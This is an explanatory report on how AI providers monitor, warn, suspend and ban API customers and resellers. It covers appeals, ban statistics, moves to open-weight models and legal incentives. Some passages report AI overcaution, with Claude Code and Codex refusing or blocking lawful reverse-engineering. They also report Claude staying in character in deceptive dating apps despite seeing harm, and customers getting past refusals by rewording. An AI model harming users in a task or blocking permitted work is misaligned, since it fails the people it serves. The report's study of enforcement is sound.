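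Gateways would have to build and maintain such a system, which might be expensive for a small one. They might also worry that a provider would use the codes to see which customers were growing fastest and offer them a direct contract. Some integrators choose a cloud because it doesn't share their data with the model provider, and a permanent code would let the provider build a history of each integrator even if it never learned their names. A cloud could limit this by sending a code only with serious alerts. The provider could still notice if customers on two clouds triggered the same kind of alert, but it couldn't tell whether they were the same company.

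Providers could also contractually require resellers to verify customers, keep records for a set time, answer urgent questions within a day and enforce one another's bans. AWS and Microsoft already do much of this and could absorb the cost of the rest. A small gateway might not be able to, and strict terms could drive it out of business. A provider might welcome that, because gateways make it easier for integrators to switch providers, so regulators would have reason to ask whether each duty was necessary for safety.

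Contracts don't bind resellers who never signed one. To address these resellers, Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers give buyers a simple way to check whether an answer came from the model they paid for. This would expose resellers who substitute cheaper models, and might persuade some buyers to leave them. It would not detect a reseller who used a stolen key to supply the real model, because the answers would be genuine.

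Zhang and colleagues also propose cheaper access for academics, and collaborations where a colleague in a supported country runs the queries. Many customers of the resellers they studied were researchers, often at Chinese institutions, who seem to have wanted an ordinary service they couldn't buy or afford. Serving some of them legitimately would shrink the market that stolen keys supply. But discounts cost money, and they wouldn't help people the provider excludes for national security reasons.

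Providers have the most reason to share information about threats when one theft affects several of them. The group that broke into the AI company's testing system took keys for more than one provider, so the first provider to notice could have warned the others to cancel the stolen keys. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but it doesn't describe a routine system for passing on stolen keys or the names of banned customers.

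Sharing names carries more risk than sharing technical details. If one provider wrongly identified the toy maker as a fraudster and the others relied on that finding, the toy maker could lose access to every major model, with no obvious place to appeal. Competitors that jointly decide whom to refuse may also breach competition law, and privacy law may limit what they can exchange about individuals. Providers could avoid much of this risk by sharing evidence of an attack, such as the network addresses it came from, and leaving each company to investigate its own customers.

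## Warnings, suspension and loss of access

A provider that believes a product is breaking its rules does not have to close the account. It can hold back one answer, warn the integrator or cut off a single end user, and in serious cases it can skip these steps. For the talking bear, the possible responses would work like this:

| Response | What the bear does | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | Goes quiet after one question | One child, briefly |
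| Warn the integrator | Carries on as before | Nobody yet |
| Block one end user | Stops answering in one home | One household |
| Suspend the organisation | Stops answering everywhere, perhaps for days | All eight thousand households |
| Close the account | Stops for good, unless the toy maker finds another model | The same households, and users of the toy maker's other products |
| Refer a person to the authorities | Depends on the other steps | Possibly only the person reported |

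### From one blocked answer to a referral

The mildest response may look to an end user like a slow connection. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that the company may run another automated check before returning an answer, then release or withhold it. The check alone does not mean that OpenAI has found a violation. OpenAI suggests that integrators show a loading spinner during the delay.

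Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, can switch to an older model instead of refusing a request. If a classifier marks a request to a Fable model or Opus 5.5 as cyber-related, Claude Code reruns it on Opus 4.8 and stays on that model until the user changes it, according to *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

A warning leaves the product running while the integrator fixes it. OpenAI usually cuts off an organisation's access to GPT-5 only if its high-risk requests continue for seven days after a warning. A week is probably enough for a careless toy maker to add a filter, but it also lets a scammer keep using the model during that time.

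OpenAI can also block a single end user's safety identifier, but says it cannot currently undo such a block. A toy company can appeal a mistaken suspension, so a mistaken block on one child using its toy could last longer.

A provider can report someone to the authorities while the product stays online. When someone tries to generate or upload child sexual abuse material, OpenAI bans them and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports. If the person was using an integrator's product, OpenAI also notifies the integrator and gives it a chance to ban them.

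### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

OpenAI's procedure for its cybersecurity models combines several of these steps. Suppose a security company that OpenAI has approved as a partner sells a tool that finds weaknesses in its customers' websites. One of its 200 customers starts using the tool on a rival's site.

Automated systems monitor the traffic for suspicious activity. Once the activity passes an unpublished threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". The security company's software can recognise this code, so its staff would know that the error came from a policy decision and not a server fault.

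If the company sends a different safety identifier for each customer, OpenAI may cut off only the customer attacking a rival. If it sends none, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation, and the other 199 customers would lose access too.

Identifiers may also affect when a person reviews the case. OpenAI promises human review and warnings before it revokes one user's access. It makes no such promise for a whole organisation, and says only that it may limit access while it reviews the activity. A company without identifiers could therefore lose its product before the review is done.

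Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) face the same thresholds. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from them that look suspicious, because it normally has no stored text to review later. If the product displays an answer while the model is still writing it, the error from a blocked request can appear partway through. OpenAI does not explain what its staff review in ZDR cases, where they normally can't read the conversations.

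With GPT-5, an organisation usually has seven days to stop the risky requests before it loses access, but with models that OpenAI rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity, the seven days begin after it has lost access. This stricter order is reasonable, since an attacker with a week's warning might finish the attack. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access before the seven days end.

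OpenAI says it is still calibrating these checks and may sometimes flag legitimate research or defensive work. Such mistakes affect honest security companies, because a customer testing its own website makes much the same requests as an attacker testing someone else's.

### How notices and appeals work

Most warnings arrive by email, so a company can miss one if the address on the account belongs to someone who has left. Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide* tells resellers to keep administrators' addresses up to date and warns that Microsoft can suspend a service immediately.

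OpenAI lets integrators route notices about individual end users directly to their own support or investigation staff. The *Safety* section of OpenAI's API reference describes a record called a safety case, which contains an identifier, the time, the type of notice (warning or deactivation), and sometimes a reason.

OpenAI's safety alert does not include the ID of the request, so an integrator might learn that OpenAI had deactivated one of the integrator's users and still have to guess which conversation was responsible. OpenAI does include the request ID in a separate alert for cases where a model may have transferred or destroyed data unintentionally.

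Providers have some reason to be vague. A full explanation would help the toy maker fix its bear, but it would also show a scammer what the classifiers detect. Giving a general category and a few request IDs would be a sensible compromise, because the integrator could look up the flagged messages without learning how the provider detected them.

OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* tells customers to appeal through the link in the warning email. OpenAI asks them for the dates of any suspected break-in and details of charges they don't recognise, so it evidently expects that some of them have had their keys stolen.

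The other providers differ mainly in how widely they count violations and how much they say about contacting the customer first:

- Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds across the whole API account. If the toy maker also ran a chatbot for shop owners on that account, violations by both products would count together. A banned customer has to log in to reach the appeal form, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can request a review from the login screen.
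- Google may first email a Gemini API customer to understand the product and discuss how to bring it within the rules. It can then limit the customer's usage, suspend access or, as a last resort, close it permanently. Notices of suspension or closure include a link for appeals.
- Microsoft emails a customer after confirming abuse and usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending it. Severe or recurring abuse is an exception.

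Google keeps Gemini API prompts and answers for 55 days to detect violations, compared with OpenAI's usual 30. The extra time reduces privacy, but it also gives Google's staff longer to compare an appeal with the product's actual output.

### When the provider is wrong

Developers' complaints describe what a mistaken suspension is like. These are individual reports, and a customer who had broken the rules might not mention it.

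In April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at a company called Belo. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's email did not identify the rule Belo had supposedly broken. Belo regained access after 15 hours and a public outcry, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive. These were staff accounts, so Belo's employees lost a work tool. If Belo had been selling a product built on the API, its customers would have lost service too.

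The way a suspension notice is written can add to the confusion. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme describes how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their accounts. The email was addressed to the individual and offered a personal appeal, so alpinisme searched their own recent activity for a cause. Colleagues realised that Anthropic had suspended the whole company only when they compared messages.

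A suspension on a cloud platform can block access to more than the model. In *Urgent*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer said that an automated flag on one AI project in March 2026 had locked them out of their entire Google Cloud account. The developer suspected a false positive or a leaked key, and feared that the suspension would spread to an Android app already in use. If the toy maker kept its speech-to-text server in the same cloud account it used for the model, a suspension might leave the bear unable to use even another company's model.

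After a developer's post about a banned Google account spread widely in November 2026, Google admitted a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems, which it said was unrelated to AI use. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports Google's statement that it normally responds to misuse of Gemini by giving a warning and then disabling only that service. But Google's rules for the Gemini API still allow it to close access to "other Google services" for serious violations.

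Small customers may struggle to get a provider's attention. The developer in the November case had a viral post and a reply from someone at Google DeepMind, but Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form. In *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, another Google customer had expected an answer within two business days and was still waiting after two weeks. On Microsoft's forum, Le (2026) complained in *Azure AI Foundry* that he could no longer deploy models after a small batch of requests, and did not want to pay for support. A Microsoft moderator replied that the abuse-detection system had blocked the account and that only an appeal could lift the block.

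In unverified reports from November 2026, OpenAI users described sudden account closures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) reported that the closures included free API accounts, and VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) relayed complaints that OpenAI had rejected appeals within minutes. If those complaints are accurate, a person is unlikely to have examined the appeals closely, so a quick reply isn't necessarily better.

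These stories can't show how often providers make mistakes, but they affect more than a few vocal customers. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company overturned about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of that year, across all its services.

A developer on OpenAI's forum argued in *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information* that OpenAI should refuse an end user's bad request instead of answering it and later banning the company that passed it on. This is a fair point about a careless product, since a refusal would help its maker find the fault, but it doesn't apply to a click farm, where no single request gives OpenAI a reason to refuse.

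### When the provider waits too long

A provider can avoid mistaken suspensions by investigating first, but harmful products keep running in the meantime. In the earlier example, two stages of detection left a list of 405 harmful customers and about 250 innocent ones. If the provider suspended everyone on the list during a week-long investigation, the innocent customers would lose about 1,750 days of service in total, whereas suspending no one would let the harmful products run for another 2,835 days in total.

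Those totals are not enough to choose between the two policies, because they count every product equally. If most of the 405 are sending advertising spam, letting them run for another week does limited damage, and shutting down 250 honest businesses to prevent it would be hard to defend. But even another hour is too long if one of them is coaxing children into sending photographs. The provider should therefore decide how quickly to act based on how serious the suspected harm is, as well as how sure the provider is of it.

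The harm from suspending an honest product also depends on what the product does. If eight thousand talking toy bears went silent, some children would be upset at bedtime. Suddenly losing a tool that a hospital uses to translate for patients could be dangerous, and the provider has no way to warn the patients itself.

Milder steps can reduce both kinds of harm while an investigation continues. Google's temporary usage limits would restrain a spammer, who needs to send thousands of messages, while leaving a small honest product almost unaffected. They would do little to stop a romance scammer who needs only a few long conversations. A provider could apply stricter filters to the bear's answers about fire, medicine and sex, but not to its answers about harmless subjects such as the moon.

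Providers need a deadline for moving from warnings to suspension and loss of access. AkiraBot, a program that spammed small businesses' websites, was active for about seven months before OpenAI disabled one of its keys. A provider that sends warnings but never suspends anyone gives a deliberate offender no reason to stop.

### Where a banned product can go

The makers of a banned product may try to return under another name. Five builders recreated their chatbots after OpenAI removed the originals from its GPT Store. FoloToy may also have regained access, since it was still advertising an OpenAI model months after its suspension. These cases are far too few to estimate how many of those who try to return succeed.

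A banned developer can also switch to another provider's API, and the new provider may not know about the ban. Owners of the Kumma bear could already choose between OpenAI and Mistral models on a web page, so the toy might still have worked after losing one supplier.

Other products are harder to move. In late 2024, Google announced changes to its abuse monitoring about a month before they took effect. In *Need clarification in latest email about upcoming changes to "Abuse Monitoring"* (2024), a developer worried that interactive story games might have to move to another service in that time. Even if the new API accepts the same kind of request, the new model may follow the old instructions badly, so a careful developer has to test everything again.

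The third option is an open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights, which are the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Once someone has a copy, the model's developer can't take it back. There is no API key to cancel, and the developer doesn't see the conversations.

Some people who were not running scams also made this move in autumn 2026. They had been using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to work out how their own devices functioned, so they could remove advertisements from smart TVs or revive gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned. Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that Claude Code began refusing such work and that some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex.

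Security researcher Matt Brown began buying hardware to run models himself because he found the large companies' rules unpredictable. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes how Brown used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. Overly strict checks can drive away legitimate users, and the provider then loses business without becoming any safer.

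There is less evidence about malicious services. Investigators can sometimes tell which models criminals use, but they seldom learn whether a ban made a service change its model. In June 2026, Antipov reported in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* that hackers were abandoning the big commercial chatbots in large numbers. This suggests that refusals, as well as bans, may push people towards other models.

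CrowdStrike, a security company, examined four hacking groups active between May and August. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). Four groups are not a fair sample of all hackers. But if a group that already uses both loses its Claude accounts, it can shift more of the work to DeepSeek, so the loss may not end the attack.

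### What the move costs

Bans disrupt harmful products even if the operators move elsewhere, contrary to the common objection that bans only move the harm. Moving takes time, and a scam earns nothing while its operators rebuild it. They may lose prepaid credit and working instructions, and may have to pass another identity check. One Codex user who said OpenAI had banned them for examining Samsung TVs put the cost of the ban at about $500. Running a large model at home requires a powerful computer and some skill, which VPNLab.io notes would put this kind of work out of reach for many ordinary gadget owners.

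The loss of quality depends on the task. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest closed ones, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's open models are closing the gap with the United States. A few months may matter a great deal for work at the edge of what AI can do, such as finding obscure flaws in well-protected software. The hacking groups used Claude heavily when they could have used DeepSeek for everything, which suggests that at least some attackers still thought the closed models were worth the trouble.

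Suppose a restricted model can find a certain kind of flaw today and an open model will be able to do so in six months. Banning an attacker from the restricted model gives software companies up to six months to find and fix those flaws. The ban is useful if they use that time, but it does not keep the capability from the attacker permanently.

For a romance scam, the gap between open models and the provider's models hardly matters, because a year-old open model could probably write the messages well enough. Switching would still take the scammer some time and money, but perhaps only a few days' work. A better reason for the ban is that it interrupts conversations already under way, and some victims may use the pause to talk to a friend or their bank.

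A move to open weights also makes later harm harder to detect. While the scammer uses an API, the provider may notice a pattern or receive a victim's report and act on it. Someone who runs the model on their own computer has no provider to do this. Many people who use open models rent computing power, though, and the hosting company can still close their accounts. The scammer could then take the same model to another host, which would probably take less work than changing models.

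## What enforcement figures and outside studies show

Every six months, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned and how many of those bans it has reversed on appeal. The figures cover every kind of account, so they give little information about products built on its API. Providers' case reports are more detailed, and some researchers have searched for harmful services themselves. None of this evidence shows what share of harmful products a provider catches.

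### Anthropic's bans and appeals

The published figures run from late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last column below is the number of reversals divided by the number of appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
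| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals almost 25-fold. Anthropic published the numbers without explaining the change.

Only about 3.5% of the banned accounts appealed, so the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded can't be read as the share of all bans that were wrong. If the only wrong bans were those overturned on appeal, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in 11.4 million bans, or about 0.4%. If the accounts that didn't appeal were just as likely to be innocent as those that did, it made about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two. A person running hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but some innocent people also give up, and Anthropic may reject appeals that it should accept. The rise in successful appeals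 could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026 or that it became more willing to admit them.

The ban count is even harder to interpret, because Anthropic does not separate consumer accounts from API accounts. Suppose 11.39 million of the banned accounts were fake consumer accounts and 10,000 belonged to API customers. If Anthropic then caught half as many API customers, the total would fall by 0.04%, and nobody outside the company would notice.

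Anthropic may also have begun to ban people for more reasons. For early 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on which countries it serves, though it may only have described its existing practice more fully. The new wording already applied to that period's count of 1.45 million, so it can't explain the later jump by itself.

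Counting accounts also exaggerates some kinds of abuse. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic attributed one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba and another of 5,380 to Moonshot, which it accused of copying its models. Each pool adds thousands to the count, while a fraudulent product with a single API account adds one, however many people it cheats. The two pools are only an example, since together they make up less than 0.1% of the bans in early 2026.

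European law requires Anthropic to publish more detailed figures, but the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, and not the API.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has examined a small group of its bans much more closely. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They wrote a summary of each account's activity, extracted the techniques it described and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattack methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

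They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Security teams often multiply such factors, which gives a score of zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who had built working malware would still score highly before finding a victim.

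About two-thirds of the accounts, 560, used Claude to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that difference comes from the scoring method, which gives lateral movement a high weight.

The share of accounts with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru and colleagues treat this as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous. That may be true, but the share would also rise if the mix of attackers stayed the same while Anthropic got better at catching the serious ones. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also point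 out that more of the later attackers wanted help inside networks they had already entered, but better detection could produce that pattern too.

The sample also probably overrepresents people who used Claude heavily or were careless about hiding their plans, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. A study of banned accounts can't include those attackers, or people who misused Claude without being caught.

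Most of these accounts belonged to attackers rather than to companies with a product, and 80% of them misused Claude Code, so the study is weak evidence about harmful integrations. Still, the number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk, which is useful to know when designing a monitor. A state-sponsored espionage campaign used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out because its operators had connected the steps so that Claude could carry out much of the attack on its own. A monitor that only counted kinds of suspicious request would have ranked the campaign among dozens of ordinary cases.

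### Products in Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several operations that were products or services. In some, Claude was part of the finished product, and in others the developers used it mainly to write the software. This affects what a ban can achieve, because a product that needs Claude for every answer stops working when it loses access, at least until its maker finds another model or account.

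| Product | What Claude did | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake dating apps | Wrote the messages of invented people | At least 25,000 users contacted in two weeks | Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies |
| Surveillance platform for the Persian Gulf | Sorted social media users and wrote briefings | Pilot stage | Anthropic banned the account before finding any sign of full operation |
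| Election-manipulation platform in Malaysia | Helped build the software and rewrote news | About 1,000 fake accounts | Anthropic banned the account |
| Phone-surveillance system in Mali | Helped design and write the software | About 25 million SIM cards | The system stayed in use with other models |
| Platform for life-science researchers | Answered researchers' requests | Dozens of researchers | The operator regained access within days |

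The dating apps are the clearest example of a harmful integration. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 of them for users in the United States, who had to buy coins to keep talking. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were Claude playing invented people. The rest were real people the studio paid to make video calls and otherwise convince users that the apps were genuine. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented people and about 2.36 million messages.

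The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made its money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some with people who were seriously ill or in distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic does not say how it found the apps or how long they had been running. Nearly all the accounts came through unofficial resellers, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts with its broader checks for account abuse, so it may have noticed the resold access before it understood what the product did.

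Anthropic caught the surveillance platform earlier. The account behind it gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each author's location, political leaning and membership of one of six groups, such as clerical, military or young people. Claude then wrote briefings in formal Arabic, styled as government reports. Anthropic linked the work to the company S2T, whose brochure the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. According to that investigation, later stages of the company's services included infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into people's devices. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026 and found no evidence that those later stages had reached real targets.

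The Malaysian platform was further along. Anthropic traced it to a technology company in Istanbul that sold political influence as a service. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, managed fake accounts and ran an invented news site. Claude refused several requests, including one involving a defamatory dossier on a politician, but the customer accepted milder wording and kept building. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities online. The customer's dashboards recorded millions of views for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify that figure.

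A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring all three national mobile networks. A ban came too late to stop the product, because the finished software could run on the service's own computers with a local model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company had also seen other actors move to open models after its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*).

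In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. Anthropic investigated and found a research platform that gave dozens of scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't sell it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the traffic, but this barely interrupted the service. The operator was back within days under new identities, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

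Other providers helped with some of these investigations. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to an account mass-producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. AkiraBot, the spam program built on OpenAI's API, would also fit in the table above, although SentinelOne uncovered it.

A selection of notable cases can't show how often Anthropic catches a product early, and the company doesn't date the first harmful request in most of these cases. The report's biology section is more informative because Anthropic started with a defined group and period, so it could count harmless projects as well as worrying ones. It examined 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It could still miss anyone whose connection to those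 institutions it hadn't noticed.

### Services that researchers found for themselves

Researchers can also look for harmful products where their makers advertise them. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of malicious services built on language models, examined 212 services found through underground marketplaces.

*Malla* describes sellers who either misuse a public API, such as OpenAI's, or run an uncensored model (one without the usual refusals), such as Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored or Pygmalion-13B. The seller puts a website or another API in front of the model and charges people who want malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages. A seller who misuses a public API is an integrator whose product is malicious by design, and the buyers are its end users. Tech Policy Press highlighted the finding that OpenAI's models powered some of these services.

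The study is good evidence that such products reached the market despite the providers' checks. It can't show how many others the providers stopped before anyone advertised them. It also leaves out tools that people build for their own use. A romance scammer, for example, has no reason to advertise a chatbot on a criminal forum when victims are supposed to think it is a person.

A later study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), looked mainly at uncensored models. It searched seven public directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications and 543 models behind them. Of those models, 173 were uncensored versions of 98 open-source models, and 52 of the applications used them. The study also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums.

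Those 52 applications are 28% of the sample, but not all of them are criminal. Many offered uncensored chat, erotic role-play or storytelling, which can be lawful, while others helped with hacking or malicious code. The two studies can't show whether criminals moved from APIs to open models, because one began with underground marketplaces and the other mostly with public directories. The later study does show that a substantial number of these products worked without any closed provider's API, so they would still work if OpenAI banned all its harmful customers.

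Neither count measures how well providers detect misuse. Researchers could get closer by reporting each service to the provider behind it and recording what happened, as Shen and colleagues did with chatbots in the GPT Store. But that would still measure how providers respond to reports, and a provider might do that well while finding almost no misuse on its own.

### What providers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and others were stricter than before.

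Companies did relatively well on usage policies, with an average of 69%. Anthropic scored 100%, Google 80% and OpenAI 60%. But all 13 companies earned two of the category's five points just by stating who may use their models and for what. The other three points cover how the company enforces its policy, whether it publishes enforcement statistics and how its rules vary by region. The companies together earned about half of those points, and OpenAI earned only one of its three.

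Anthropic's full score also does not show whether its enforcement works. A provider can earn the point for statistics by disclosing any at all, so a single ban count as hard to interpret as the ones above could be enough.

Companies disclosed much less about how people use their models. They scored an average of 25% on usage data and 29% on impact, a category that includes the main outside products built on each model. On usage data, Anthropic scored 60%, OpenAI 20% and Google 0%. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Stanford University (2025) described the industry as "systemically opaque" about how people use models and how this affects society. Microsoft declined to take part and has no score.

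Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has since reviewed a similar set of practices at 13 providers. The review covered more than 150 documents and looked at, among other things, how companies report incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Such reviews can put pressure on companies to publish more, but they measure openness, and a company could be open about its enforcement even if that enforcement were poor.

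### Figures that would measure success

The easiest improvement would be to break down the existing counts. A provider could report API bans separately from consumer bans, give the cause of each, and count organisations as well as accounts. It could break down successful appeals in the same way. If 3% of consumer appeals succeeded but 20% of appeals from API customers did, the provider would know that it was shutting down too many honest businesses, which the combined figure would not show.

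Anthropic already breaks down its child safety figures by detection method. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing files with known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Social networks also break down their figures. In Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2025, the social network Jodel received 675,077 user reports of discrimination and violence, took action 475,876 times and resolved reports in an average of 31 minutes (Jodel, 2026).

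Jodel starts measuring its response time when someone complains. For a harmful product, it would be more useful to measure the time from the first harmful request to the provider's action, and how many people the product had reached by then. The dating apps contacted 25,000 people in two weeks, so even a few days' delay could matter a great deal.

Time to detection has a serious weakness, because it covers only the products a provider eventually finds. If a provider caught ten scams within a week and missed ten others, its average would be less than a week. If it then improved its monitoring and found the other ten, its average would get much worse.

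A provider could learn about the harmful products it misses by picking API customers at random and investigating each one thoroughly, even if no classifier had flagged it. This would be slow if harmful products are rare. At the 0.1% rate in the earlier made-up example, a sample of 1,000 customers would contain one harmful product on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The provider could sample more heavily from riskier groups, such as products for children, and then adjust the totals to account for the uneven sampling.

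Planting test products would be the most direct way to measure how well a provider detects harmful ones. Suppose an independent tester opened 100 accounts and ran a small product on each, 50 of them harmful and 50 harmless but unusual. Software would simulate the end users so that nobody got hurt. If the provider stopped 30 of the harmful products, its detection rate would be 60%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The harmless products would measure false alarms, which are just as important. If the provider stopped five of them, its false alarm rate would be 10%, which would be disastrous across hundreds of thousands of customers.

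PIRG ran a small version of this test when it built its imitation teddy bears, but it tested only whether it could get access. A full test would have to run for weeks to give the monitoring a fair chance to work. The investigators should not know which accounts belong to the tester, and someone outside the provider should design the products, because a provider could easily plant ones it already knew how to find. Simulated conversations may also look less natural than real ones, which could make the test products easier to catch than real scams.

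## Commercial and legal incentives to look or to look away

A provider that finds a harmful product pays for the search and then loses a customer. Most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers, such as the users of a fake dating app. Outsiders can't yet measure how well providers look for harmful products, but providers' incentives give some idea of where they are likely to look hard and where they aren't.

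### Revenue and the cost of investigating

A provider has the most revenue to lose by offending its largest customers. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put businesses at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June and counted more than 1,000 that paid over $1 million a year. If an investigator costs $100 an hour, a year's revenue from one of those customers would pay for more than 10,000 hours of investigation. Some large customers can also negotiate different rules. For example, Anthropic may tailor its usage policy for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

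Revenue is a poor explanation for why providers didn't stop many of the known harmful products sooner, because those products brought in so little. AkiraBot, which spammed small businesses' websites, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which launched at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If each advertisement took 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, writing to 80,000 websites would have cost about $22. OpenAI therefore had no financial reason to protect the customer and little reason to spend an hour investigating it.

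A large provider can afford to investigate flagged customers. In the earlier made-up example, two stages of detection left about 655 of them. Investigating each one for a full week would cost about $2.6 million at the same hourly rate, while Anthropic's 1,000 largest customers pay it more than $1 billion a year. A small provider might not be able to afford this.

Javadi and colleagues list two other reasons providers may hesitate to monitor customers. Monitoring uses processing power and storage, and customers with commercially sensitive work may refuse to accept it. The computing cost is now minor for text, since systems such as Anthropic's Clio are cheap to run. The prospect of customers refusing monitoring led Anthropic to change its policy in 2026.

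### The argument for "playing dumb"

A provider may also worry that knowing about a harmful product will make it legally responsible. When Javadi and colleagues wrote in 2020, the EU's E-Commerce Directive said that a company that passively stored information for its users was not liable for illegal material it didn't know about. Once it knew, it had to remove the material quickly.

Monitoring could therefore make a provider look too active to qualify for the protection, or give it knowledge that triggers a duty to act. Javadi and colleagues concluded that providers might prefer to "play dumb". They also doubted that model providers qualified at all, because running a model involves much more than storing a customer's files.

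EU law has since dealt with the first danger. In June 2021 the Court of Justice decided a YouTube case that Javadi and colleagues had cited as pending, and held that using technology to detect infringing videos does not by itself make a platform too active to keep its protection from liability. Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a company does not lose that protection just for investigating illegal content voluntarily, diligently and in good faith.

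A company that discovers a scam must still act on it or risk losing the Act's protection from liability, which gives companies a reason not to look. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. Its protection applies to information that customers supply, so it may not cover the answers that a provider's own model writes for a toy bear.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post, whether or not the service knew about it, so a service has no reason to avoid learning about harmful posts. But courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers model-generated text. If it doesn't, ordinary negligence and product liability law apply, and the provider's liability can depend heavily on what it knew.

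A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how monitoring can add to a provider's legal risk. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If OpenAI had never run a classifier, the parents would have had one less argument that it should have intervened.

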